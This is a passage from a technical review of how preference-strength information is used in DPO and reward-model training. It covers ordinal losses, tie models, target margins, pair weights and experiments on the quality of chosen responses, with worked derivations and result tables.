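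Even the successful version does not show that the comparisons in close pairs are useful, because supervised fine-tuning does not use the rejected response. With ratings this close, the chosen response may be one of two good answers. Fine-tuning on the rejected responses from the same 7,387 pairs would test this. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the text of the answers and not from the annotator's choice between them.

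## The case for modelling preference strength statistically

Some researchers emphasise decisive wins, others confident labels, and others close pairs, but most of their methods rely on weights or targets that a developer chose by hand. A fourth group wants to start with a statistical model of how people come to call a response "slightly" or "much" better. The loss is then the negative log-probability of the recorded labels, and the model determines how strongly each pair influences training.

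### What winners alone cannot show

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the problem originates in the data. In their example, a developer compares two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Model B gives slightly better written answers on the other two, each worth 0.2 units. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far more valuable to the developer.

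Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the winners can always pick the model the developer would most prefer. A second developer, for example, might value the same three improvements at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Both developers record identical winners, so any algorithm gives them the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Training routinely makes such trade-offs. When they followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

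The proof treats each label as certain, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of judges who agree would reveal the reward difference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that this share doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give both improvements about the same reward difference.

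They address this by asking annotators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. Annotators said this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than simply choosing a winner. One pair, in which the rejected response was just a spreadsheet error message, had a value of 6.34, compared with 0.13 for a pair with two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

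In the DPO version of the method, the loss is (z − w)², where z is the model's implicit margin for a pair and w is the amount. This resembles IPO with a separate target for each pair. On held-out pairs, the squared error between margins and amounts was 56% lower than with plain DPO. However, the method trains on exactly this error, while plain DPO doesn't fit its margins to the scale of the amounts, so this may explain some of the gap.

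Whitfill and Slocum also criticise the Bradley-Terry model because the amounts are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution. But the model assumes logistic variation between judgements of the same pair, and doesn't specify how reward differences vary between pairs. Whitfill and Slocum report that the amounts led to better results than winners alone on benchmarks such as Arena Hard.

### Giving ties a probability

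A smaller step is to let annotators declare a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, judges cannot perceive differences below a threshold α, and call such pairs even. If d is the reward difference between A and B, then

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set α to log 3, or about 1.10. Two equally good responses then tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. At d = 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4% and the rest are ties.

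The formula for a win is the same as the one for a target margin of α. This partly answers the objection that, with a target margin, the chances of A and B winning do not add up to 1, since the missing probability can belong to ties. A constant target margin therefore matches how a proper statistical model treats wins but leaves out the tied pairs, which stop the rewards from drifting apart. A tied pair has a gradient factor of σ(α − d) − σ(α + d), which is 0 at d = 0 and −0.67 at d = 2, where the minus sign means that the pair pulls the two rewards together.

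Chen and colleagues built this model into DPO, along with a similar one by Davidson (1970). For their translation experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made translations worse. The tie-aware versions avoided this. Tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to its reference model, even under plain DPO. Developers can therefore keep ties safely by using the tie-aware versions, but the experiments don't show that ties improve a model.

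### Ordinal regression: learning the thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences* extends the same idea to graded labels. With HelpSteer2-Preference's three grades in each direction plus a tie, six thresholds divide the possible reward differences into seven intervals. The model assumes that an annotator perceives the true difference s plus some logistic noise, and reports the grade of the interval where the result falls. For a grade whose interval runs from a to b,

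P(grade) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

The highest grade has no upper limit (b = ∞) and the lowest has no lower limit (a = −∞). Training minimises −log P(grade) and fits the thresholds together with the reward model. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for "A is better" mirror those for "B is better". The symmetric version with one threshold on each side is the Rao-Kupper model.

Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward model currently scores one response 2 points above the other.

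| Annotator's grade | Interval | Probability | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 3 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.63 | −0.44 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.24 | −0.74 |

The three grades favouring the other response share the remaining 0.08. The gradient of the loss has the factor σ(a − s) + σ(b − s) − 1. For the highest grade this reduces to σ(3 − s), the same as for a target margin of 3. For the grades in between, the factor changes sign at the midpoint of the interval, so a "slightly better" label moves the difference towards 1 from either side. With a hand-set target margin or pair weight, the same label would keep pushing the scores apart however far apart they already were.

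The method still needs one number set by hand, the strength of a penalty on large thresholds. Without this penalty, if every pair already falls in the right interval, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss. The best strength varied between 0.1 and 5 across models and datasets, so the data determine the relative spacing of the grades more than the overall scale.

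### Comparison with hand-set margins and weights

The experiments use three base models (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) and two training sets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3). The table shows accuracy averaged over the six combinations. "Soft labels" replace each grade with a hand-chosen probability that the preferred response is better.

| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin | 62.8 | 75.4 |
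| Pair weight | 62.0 | 76.8 |
| Soft labels | 59.9 | 73.8 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 60.1 | 75.1 |

The symmetric ordinal loss had the best average on both benchmarks and came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons. But each result comes from a single training run, and the results appear very noisy. The asymmetric version differs only in having three more free thresholds and can reproduce the symmetric one exactly, but it scored more than 3 points lower on both benchmarks.

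Another experiment raises doubts about whether the fine grading matters. The team randomly moved training labels up or down by one grade, so that "slightly better" became either a tie or "better". RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.8% with three quarters of them moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. The paper credits the learned thresholds with absorbing the errors, but the exact grades may also have contributed little. Another advantage of the ordinal loss is that it can learn from the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs that are ties. The other losses can't use these pairs because they have no winner.

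*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that the ordinal model makes milder mistakes. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average score gap was 0.50, against 3.83 for the plain loss. But the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, so part of this reduction comes from the smaller scale. The number of errors also fell, from 433 to 282, and that count doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

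Predicting the annotators' grades is a more direct test. On HelpSteer2's test set, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. When the team fitted thresholds to a finished target-margin model, the figures were only 16.1% and 48.7%. If the test set has the same mix of grades as the training data, always guessing "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 56% of the time. So the ordinal model has learned something about preference strength, while the target-margin model did worse than a constant guess. The target-margin result may be poor because the team fitted the thresholds on the reward model's training pairs, where score gaps are likely to be larger than on new pairs.

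### A noise scale for each prompt

The ordinal model assumes that judgements are equally noisy on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* drops this assumption. It starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which the chance that A beats B is σ((r_A − r_B)/q), where q is a noise scale for the prompt. A larger q brings the chance closer to 50%. The method then adds a target margin m equal to the annotator's grade, and there are two places to put it:

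- Divide first: −log σ(z/q − m)
- Subtract first: −log σ((z − m)/q)

If a pair has grade 2 and its prompt has q = 2, dividing first means the implicit margin z has to exceed 4 to pass the target, so noisier prompts need a wider separation. If we subtract first, the target stays at 2, and q only affects how sharply the loss changes on either side of it. With z = 3, the pair would fall short of the target if we divide first but pass it if we subtract first.

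The paper acknowledges that neither formula gives the probability of an annotator's grade. The targets are still 1, 2 and 3, chosen by hand, and only the scale comes from the data.

The scale q is difficult to learn because most prompts have a single comparison. Without a target margin, doubling all the rewards and the scale leaves every probability unchanged. A known margin m helps only if there is more than one comparison. Suppose we knew that (d − m)/q equals 0.5 for a pair with reward difference d and m = 2. Then q = 1 with d = 2.5 would fit, and so would q = 2 with d = 3. If the same pair appears with margins of 1 and 3, and the values of (d − m)/q are 1 and 0 respectively, subtracting one equation from the other gives q = 2, and then d = 3.

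Such combinations almost never occur in the training data. None of HelpSteer2's 6,765 prompts meets the necessary condition, and only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 do. The method therefore estimates a scale from features that prompts have in common:

1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups, with target margins but no scale.
2. Compute each pair's implicit margin with the pilot that did not train on its prompt.
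3. Train a small network to predict q from an embedding of the prompt, using the subtract-first loss on these fixed margins. It keeps q between ½ and 2.
4. Freeze the network and train the final model.

The network raises q where the pilots fall short of the target, for whatever reason, so the result is not necessarily a measure of annotators' uncertainty. The team also trained a network directly to predict the spread of annotators' grades, but its predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual spread.

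### Separating margin, scale and length

The best version also divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer3. A reward model compared each version's answers with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Both versions with a learned scale subtract the margin first.

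| Target margin | Learned scale | Length normalisation | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% | 21.6% |

Adding the scale to the target margin gained 1 point against DPO, and adding length normalisation instead gained 2. Adding both gained more than 10. In a direct comparison, the full method beat the same method without the scale on 57.7% of prompts (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The scale seems to help, at least when combined with length normalisation. However, the version without length normalisation used a scale from pilots with only 1 billion parameters, which may have made the scale look less useful on its own.

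The contribution of the strength labels is less clear. The team did not test the length-normalised version of its method without them. On a 1-billion-parameter model, target margins alone had a 50.6% win rate against DPO on the same prompts, which is no improvement. On HelpSteer2, with 224 evaluation prompts, the full method had a win rate of 64.7%, compared with 63.0% for SimPO, which normalises for length but uses neither grades nor a learned scale.

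The extra training is also substantial. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the pilots took 1,133 updates in total, while the final model and the DPO baseline took 150 each. All the main results come from one training seed. The paper calls for comparisons at equal total compute.

### Preferences over preferences

Annotators may find it hard to use a numerical scale consistently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* instead asks them which of two preference pairs, possibly with different prompts, has the larger gap between its responses. For example, an annotator would probably say that the preference between the two oxygen lists was stronger than the preference between the two photosynthesis answers.

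The method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's current implicit margin as a target for the stronger one:

−log σ(z_strong − z_weak)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to preferences instead of responses. A true likelihood would also push z_weak down, which could make the model reverse the weaker preference. The method prevents this by treating z_weak as a constant. It also limits the target to a set range and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

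Each comparison between two pairs trains only on the stronger one, so the choice of comparisons affects how often each pair is used. Random sampling trains on a pair stronger than 90% of the dataset nine times as often as one stronger than 10%, so it also weights the pairs. "Balanced" sampling uses every pair as the stronger one equally often.

In the main experiment, the team derived these labels from UltraFeedback's AI ratings and trained Llama 3.2 3B. The rival methods used the rating differences directly, which the paper calls ground-truth margins. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels. The win rates against DPO come from a reward model.

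| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval | Win rate, 5,000 pairs | AlpacaEval, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% | – | 7.7% |
| Rating difference as target | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% | 56.9% | 10.4% |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| DPO-PoP, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% | – | – |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% | 62.2% | 11.1% |

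Random sampling produced the best answers in both experiments. It led ground-truth targets by 1.1 points in the main experiment, which is within the uncertainty over six runs, and by 5.3 points with 5,000 pairs, which is outside it. Balanced sampling ranked held-out pairs much more accurately but produced worse answers, which the paper attributes to its fitting weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

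In the main experiment, the labels contained less information than the ratings they were derived from, so any advantage over ground-truth targets must come from how the method uses the labels. One likely reason is that the method's targets are in the model's own units, whereas with ground-truth targets a rating difference of 3 becomes a target of 3 whether or not that suits the chosen β. The random sampling may also help, and each pass covers twice as many examples as there are original pairs. The reward model used to score the answers was also trained on UltraFeedback, which may favour methods that closely follow that dataset's ratings.

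### Richer labels and more assumptions

The main objection to this approach is that it needs labels most datasets lack and replaces one set of assumptions with a longer set. Its supporters have reasonable answers to the concern about labelling effort. The HelpSteer datasets already include grades, a payment question adds little time, and comparing the strength of two preferences takes one yes-or-no judgement, although the annotator has to read four responses.

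*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also addresses this by mixing a few richer, inexpensive labels with ordinary pairs. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every possible rating, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that A draws the higher rating. When trained only on which response won, the model pushes chosen responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. Some pairs therefore also have labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which confine each response to part of the scale. Across four model sizes, these labels raised the average over three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points but lowered RewardBench accuracy at every size.

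The assumptions are harder to defend. Payment amounts are comparable only if a dollar means the same on every prompt, and Whitfill and Slocum's annotators did not spend real money. Ordinal regression assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds. Its scale also has a top grade, so annotators could give "much better" both to a response that avoids an obvious spelling error and to one that avoids dangerous medical advice. Supporters can reply that hand-set margins also rest on assumptions, such as equal spacing between grades, and that an explicit model at least makes predictions that researchers can check against the labels.

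HelpSteer2 has judgements from several annotators for each pair, which could show how much annotators differ in their thresholds and noise. But in the current experiments, both the ordinal model and the prompt-scale method train on one combined grade per pair, so they fit a model of individual judgement to data that has lost most of the disagreement between annotators.

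## The case for better responses over better weighting

The methods described so far start from a fixed set of preference pairs and differ in how much weight they give each pair. Some researchers think the weights matter less than the quality of the responses. They think DPO works mainly by making a model's answers more like the chosen responses, and that large margins look useful because the chosen responses in those pairs tend to be better.

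Part of this link is arithmetic. For a given rejected response, a higher chosen score means a larger external margin. If the chosen and rejected scores are independent and have equal variance, the margin and the chosen score have a correlation of 0.71. If the two scores instead have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, perhaps because some prompts are easier, the correlation between the margin and the chosen score is still 0.5. A rule that favours large margins therefore also favours good chosen responses, even if the margin itself is irrelevant. Similarly, Tsai and colleagues noticed that raising their margin threshold shifted the data towards chosen responses written by a teacher model.

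### What the DPO loss aims for

Pan and colleagues support this view with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let π⁺(y|x) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and π⁻(y|x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. The best model is then

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x) )^(1/β)

The proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, but it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to hold. Under this assumption, a pair with A chosen over B occurs with probability π⁺(A) · π⁻(B), and the reverse pair with probability π⁺(B) · π⁻(A). The loss is lowest when z equals the logarithm of their ratio, and rearranging gives the formula.

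The independence assumption is realistic when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. It fails when a judge picks the winner, because whether a response is chosen then depends on what it was compared with. Suppose a model writes A and B equally often, and a judge who sees two random samples prefers A to B 90% of the time. The z that minimises the loss is log 9, or 2.20, but the formula gives 1.69.

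Pan and colleagues draw two lessons from the formula. First, the rejected responses often matter little. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds of answer that are rare among the chosen ones, the ratio is close to zero for those answers with either set, so the two sets lead to similar models. Second, the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_DPO is exactly π⁺.

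The second lesson depends on β being 1. The paper's experiments use 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and that 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones are correct. The formula then gives a model that is correct 84% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the formula does not limit the model to the quality of the chosen responses. Doubling π⁺ also has the same effect in the formula as halving π⁻.

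Another theorem in the paper states that DPO cannot change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. The theorem treats each response's probability as a separate quantity, but a language model computes them all from shared parameters, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others.

### Experiments with fixed chosen responses

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and labelled them from best to worst. They then trained on different combinations of these responses. Every result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

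| Chosen | Rejected | Mean chosen score | Mean gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6% |

Both ways of widening the gap end at the same best-against-worst dataset. Raising the chosen responses from low to best widens the gap by 4.0 and adds 10.7 points to the win rate. Lowering the rejected responses from high to worst widens it by 5.3 but adds only 2.9 points. Per unit of gap, improving the chosen responses raises the win rate about five times as much.

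Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached 35.8%, up from 12.7% for the starting model, so imitation could achieve nearly all the improvement.

Pan and colleagues also built six datasets from the original UltraFeedback responses to separate the quality of the chosen response from the size of the gap.

| Dataset | Mean chosen score | Mean gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
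| 1. Better chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| 2. Worse chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| 3. Better chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| 4. Worse chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |
| 5. Chosen from 1, rejected from 3 | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| 6. Chosen from 3, rejected from 4 | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |

With the gap roughly constant, higher-quality chosen responses added 8.7 points (dataset 1 against 2) and 7.1 points (3 against 4). Wider gaps added 4.6 points (1 against 3) and 3.0 points (2 against 4).

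In the comparisons of gap size, the wide-gap datasets also have better chosen responses, by 0.58 and 1.44 points, although the paper describes chosen quality as constant. In the first two comparisons, each extra point of chosen score came with a win rate 2.3 to 4.0 points higher. At that rate, the better chosen responses would explain a third to a half of the 4.6-point gain and all of the 3.0-point gain.

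Datasets 5 and 6 avoid this problem, so they are the cleanest test. Dataset 5 has the same chosen responses as dataset 1, and dataset 6 has the same ones as dataset 3, so only the rejected responses differ. The wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Both gains are within AlpacaEval's usual standard error, and the larger increase in the gap produced the smaller gain.

Even the narrowest gap between the two responses averaged 1.34 points, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they are almost equally good. A single reward model also determined which responses counted as better, and its preferences may overlap with those of the AlpacaEval judge. Better chosen responses also helped on tests with definite answers, but by less. The gains were 3.0 and 1.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

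### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve when trained on preference pairs whose chosen responses are worse than its own. They hypothesise that the model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta, even when imitating the better one would make it worse. The result counts against the view that the chosen responses set the limit.

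Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original 5.9.

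The same pattern appeared with answer quality. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Llama 3.1 8B originally averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5.

Their largest test used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and compared two sets of preference pairs. In the original Tülu 3 data, the responses come from a range of strong models and GPT-4o picks the winners. In the replacement data, the chosen response always comes from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

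| Model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training | 57.2 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original data 4.44 out of 5 on average and those from Qwen 3.98, yet training on either set gave about the same results. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but training on its responses raised the Tülu model's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Qwen is stronger on competition mathematics, where it scores twice as high as the Tülu model did before this training.

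To explain this, Geng and colleagues analyse a linear classifier that learns from two teachers. Let θ_c and θ_r be the parameters of the better and worse teacher, scaled to length one. The average training step moves the student in the direction θ_c − θ_r. Because θ_c is closer to the ideal direction than θ_r, this difference always has a component towards the ideal, however poor both teachers are. The step also carries the teachers' errors, but with many parameters these are usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors and do little harm at first. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when there are more than 2,000 parameters.

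### When the difference is mostly style

The proof assumes that errors point in random directions, but two language models differ in consistent ways. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how often style alone reveals which model wrote a response. β-DPO's high-gap data carries the same risk. If the model that writes every chosen response uses headings 90% of the time and the model that writes every rejected response uses them 30% of the time, headings alone identify the chosen response in 80% of pairs. More data doesn't reduce this bias. Pan and colleagues' formula amplifies such a habit just as it amplifies correctness, which may also be why the model in the heading experiment went so far.

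Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made with many models and an AI judge, and regenerated the responses with single pairs of models. The original data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Length did not fully explain the difference, because the OLMo pairs had similar lengths. In one OLMo pair, formatting features still distinguished chosen from rejected mathematics answers well. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved three of four trained models, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

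This conflicts with a result from Geng and colleagues. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, their Qwen pairs matched the original preference data, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. The experiments used different generators and model sizes, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. The comparison also does not separate the effect of diversity from that of quality, because a judge choosing among many models' answers may find better ones.

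Results on reasoning are ambiguous in the same way. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the rejected responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely changed, while scores on science and coding rose. The quality of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected responses increased together, so either could explain the gains.

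Lee and colleagues also tested whether the answers had to be right. They paired solutions from one model in all four combinations of correct and incorrect chosen and rejected answers. Every combination improved on the starting model's 71.1% in mathematics, scoring between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. An improvement after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the intended preference. Geng and colleagues have stronger evidence, because their gains disappeared when they reversed the pairs in two experiments.

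### How both findings could be true

The two accounts agree more than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have tested only gaps beyond that point, although they used a different scale.

The two accounts disagree about whether improving the chosen responses keeps helping. In the Qwen experiments, it helped until those responses were about as good as the starting model's own answers, and made little difference after that. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and many of its responses may be worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT would write. If so, Pan and colleagues were working in a range where, on both accounts, quality should matter. They don't report scores for the starting model's own answers, which would settle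 this. Also, their largest effects were on AlpacaEval, whereas the levelling-off in the Qwen experiments was in an average over 11 benchmarks.

A derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) suggests how the accounts fit together. It describes each response by a list of features, and the direction of the DPO update is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. If the chosen response is better than the model's own answers, this difference can include qualities the model lacks. Two weak responses can still supply a useful direction if the model has room to move further that way. Making the rejected response even worse may only add flaws the model already avoids, which would widen the external margin without teaching the model much.

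High-quality chosen responses are not enough if the rejected responses are nearly as good. When Geng and colleagues paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, their strongest generator, with rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, training on these pairs made the Tülu model worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and the team suspects that the model was learning to avoid good answers.

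This evidence is discouraging for pair weighting, but indirect. Giving pairs steadily more weight as their margin grows makes sense only if pairs with wider margins are more useful for training, and both sets of experiments found little benefit from widening the gap beyond a moderate size. But the experiments compared datasets with different average gaps, and neither team tested different weights on the same pairs.

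### What open training recipes do with margins

Developers who publish their methods mostly use quality gaps to build pairs. Tülu 3, the 2024 recipe that Geng and colleagues set out to simplify, takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The size of the gap is not used after that.

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the most detailed account. It reports that further supervised fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B made its reasoning model perform worse. DPO improved performance when it used the same answers as chosen responses and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected ones, in up to 200,000 pairs. Most open reasoning models at the time skipped preference training, though SmolLM3 was an exception.

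The Olmo team's experience with its ordinary chat model suggests that better responses alone may not be enough. The team first updated the Tülu 3 approach with a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, and a newer set of models to write the responses. This brought no gain and even lowered performance compared with the older OLMo 2 data. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving too little contrast. They then included responses from weaker models in every set of candidates and used the worst response as the rejected one. *Olmo 3* describes these changes as critical to the quality of the data. The final dataset combines these judged pairs with pairs from the two Qwen models, because the two sources improved different things.

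*DharmaOCR* (2026), a smaller project that trains small models to read text from images, similarly filters its preference pairs by score gap. It accepts an imperfect chosen response if the rejected one is much worse, and avoids some pairs with small gaps on the grounds that the updates from the two responses would nearly cancel. It also deliberately keeps degenerate text as rejected responses.

Margin losses are less prominent in these accounts. Meta had already dropped its margin term for Llama 3, and the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook lists the margin loss among reward-modelling variants, separately from the standard training recipes.

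## Whether weights change what is learned or only how fast

A pair weight can change the preference a model ends up with, or only how quickly the model reaches it.

### One pair with many labels

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, and a share p of them prefer A. Let z be the model's implicit margin for A over B. Each label for A has weight g⁺ and each label for B has weight g⁻, so the average loss is

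−p · g⁺ · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · g⁻ · log σ(−z)

Its derivative with respect to z is

−p · g⁺ · (1 − σ(z)) + (1 − p) · g⁻ · σ(z)

At the minimum this is zero, so σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)) equals p · g⁺ divided by (1 − p) · g⁻. The left side is e^z, and taking logarithms gives

best z = log( p/(1 − p) ) + log( g⁺/g⁻ )

Qu and colleagues derive this formula as the basis for their learned weights.

If the two weights are equal, the last term is zero and the weight cancels. A pair that annotators split 90 to 10 has a best z of 2.20 whether its weight is 1 or 100. The weight still affects speed because the gradient is g · (σ(z) − p). With small steps, a pair with weight 3 follows the same path as a pair with weight 1, but three times as fast.

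If the weight depends on which response won, the optimum moves, which can correct for wrong labels. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A, but random errors reverse 20% of the labels. The recorded share falls to 74% and the best z falls to 1.05. Giving labels for A 3.16 times the weight of labels for B restores the best z to 2.20, its value without the errors. But a developer would already need to know the true share to choose that ratio. Qu and colleagues therefore present the correction as an ideal that assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately.

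MADPO's weights also change the optimum, because they depend on whether the reward model ranks the pair the same way as the label. The reliabilities of Luo and colleagues change it too, since they fall only when the model being trained ranks the pair the opposite way from the label.

The simple weight σ(z), which Qu and colleagues compare with their learned one, has a more drastic effect. A label for B gets the weight σ(−z), so the ratio of the weights is e^z. The formula becomes z = log(p/(1 − p)) + z, which has no solution unless p is exactly ½. With a 60–40 split in favour of A, the average gradient always points towards A. The gap keeps widening, ever more slowly, and the model's predicted probability that A is preferred would eventually approach 1, as if all the labels had favoured A.

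### Six mild preferences against four strong ones

Strength weights can reverse which response the loss favours. Suppose six annotators call A slightly better, with strength 1, and four call B much better, with strength 3. The unweighted loss favours A by log(6/4), or 0.41. With strength weights, A has a total weight of 6 and B has 12, so the loss favours B by log(12/6), or 0.69.

| Loss | Best z for A over B | Predicted share preferring A |
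|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 | 60% |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Weights of 1 and 10 | −1.90 | 13% |
| Target margins of 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 60% |

The plain loss trains the model to match the majority preference. The weighted loss gives strong preferences more influence, so its prediction of 33% no longer describes how annotators vote. B wins whenever the weight on each of the four annotators who preferred it is more than 1.5 times the weight on each of the six who preferred A. The developer may want this result, and B should win if the four noticed a dangerous error that the six missed. But if the four simply give extreme grades more often, the weighting favours B because of their grading habits.

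Target margins hardly change the result in this example. A label's gradient factor can't exceed 1, so the four labels for B can contribute at most 4 to the gradient. At z = 0, the six labels for A contribute 6 × 0.73, or 4.4, in the opposite direction. Large targets could reverse the majority here only if the target for a slight preference were below about 0.69.

Most strength-weighted training can't produce this reversal directly, because developers combine the annotators' grades for each pair before training. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades. If three annotators call A slightly better and two call B much better, their procedure drops the two strong preferences for B and records a slight preference for A. A reversal could still happen across similar pairs if the model can't distinguish a group with many slight wins for one kind of answer from a group with fewer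 strong wins for the other kind.

### Target margins do not cancel

A target margin changes the optimum even when it is the same for both winners. With target m, the best z satisfies

p · σ(m − z) = (1 − p) · σ(m + z)

For p = 0.9 and m = 2, the solution is 4.08, compared with 2.20 without a target. With the target, the model predicts that 98% of annotators prefer A.

| Share preferring A | Best z, no target | Best z, target of 2 | Prediction with the target |
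|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.71 | 94% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.08 | 98% |

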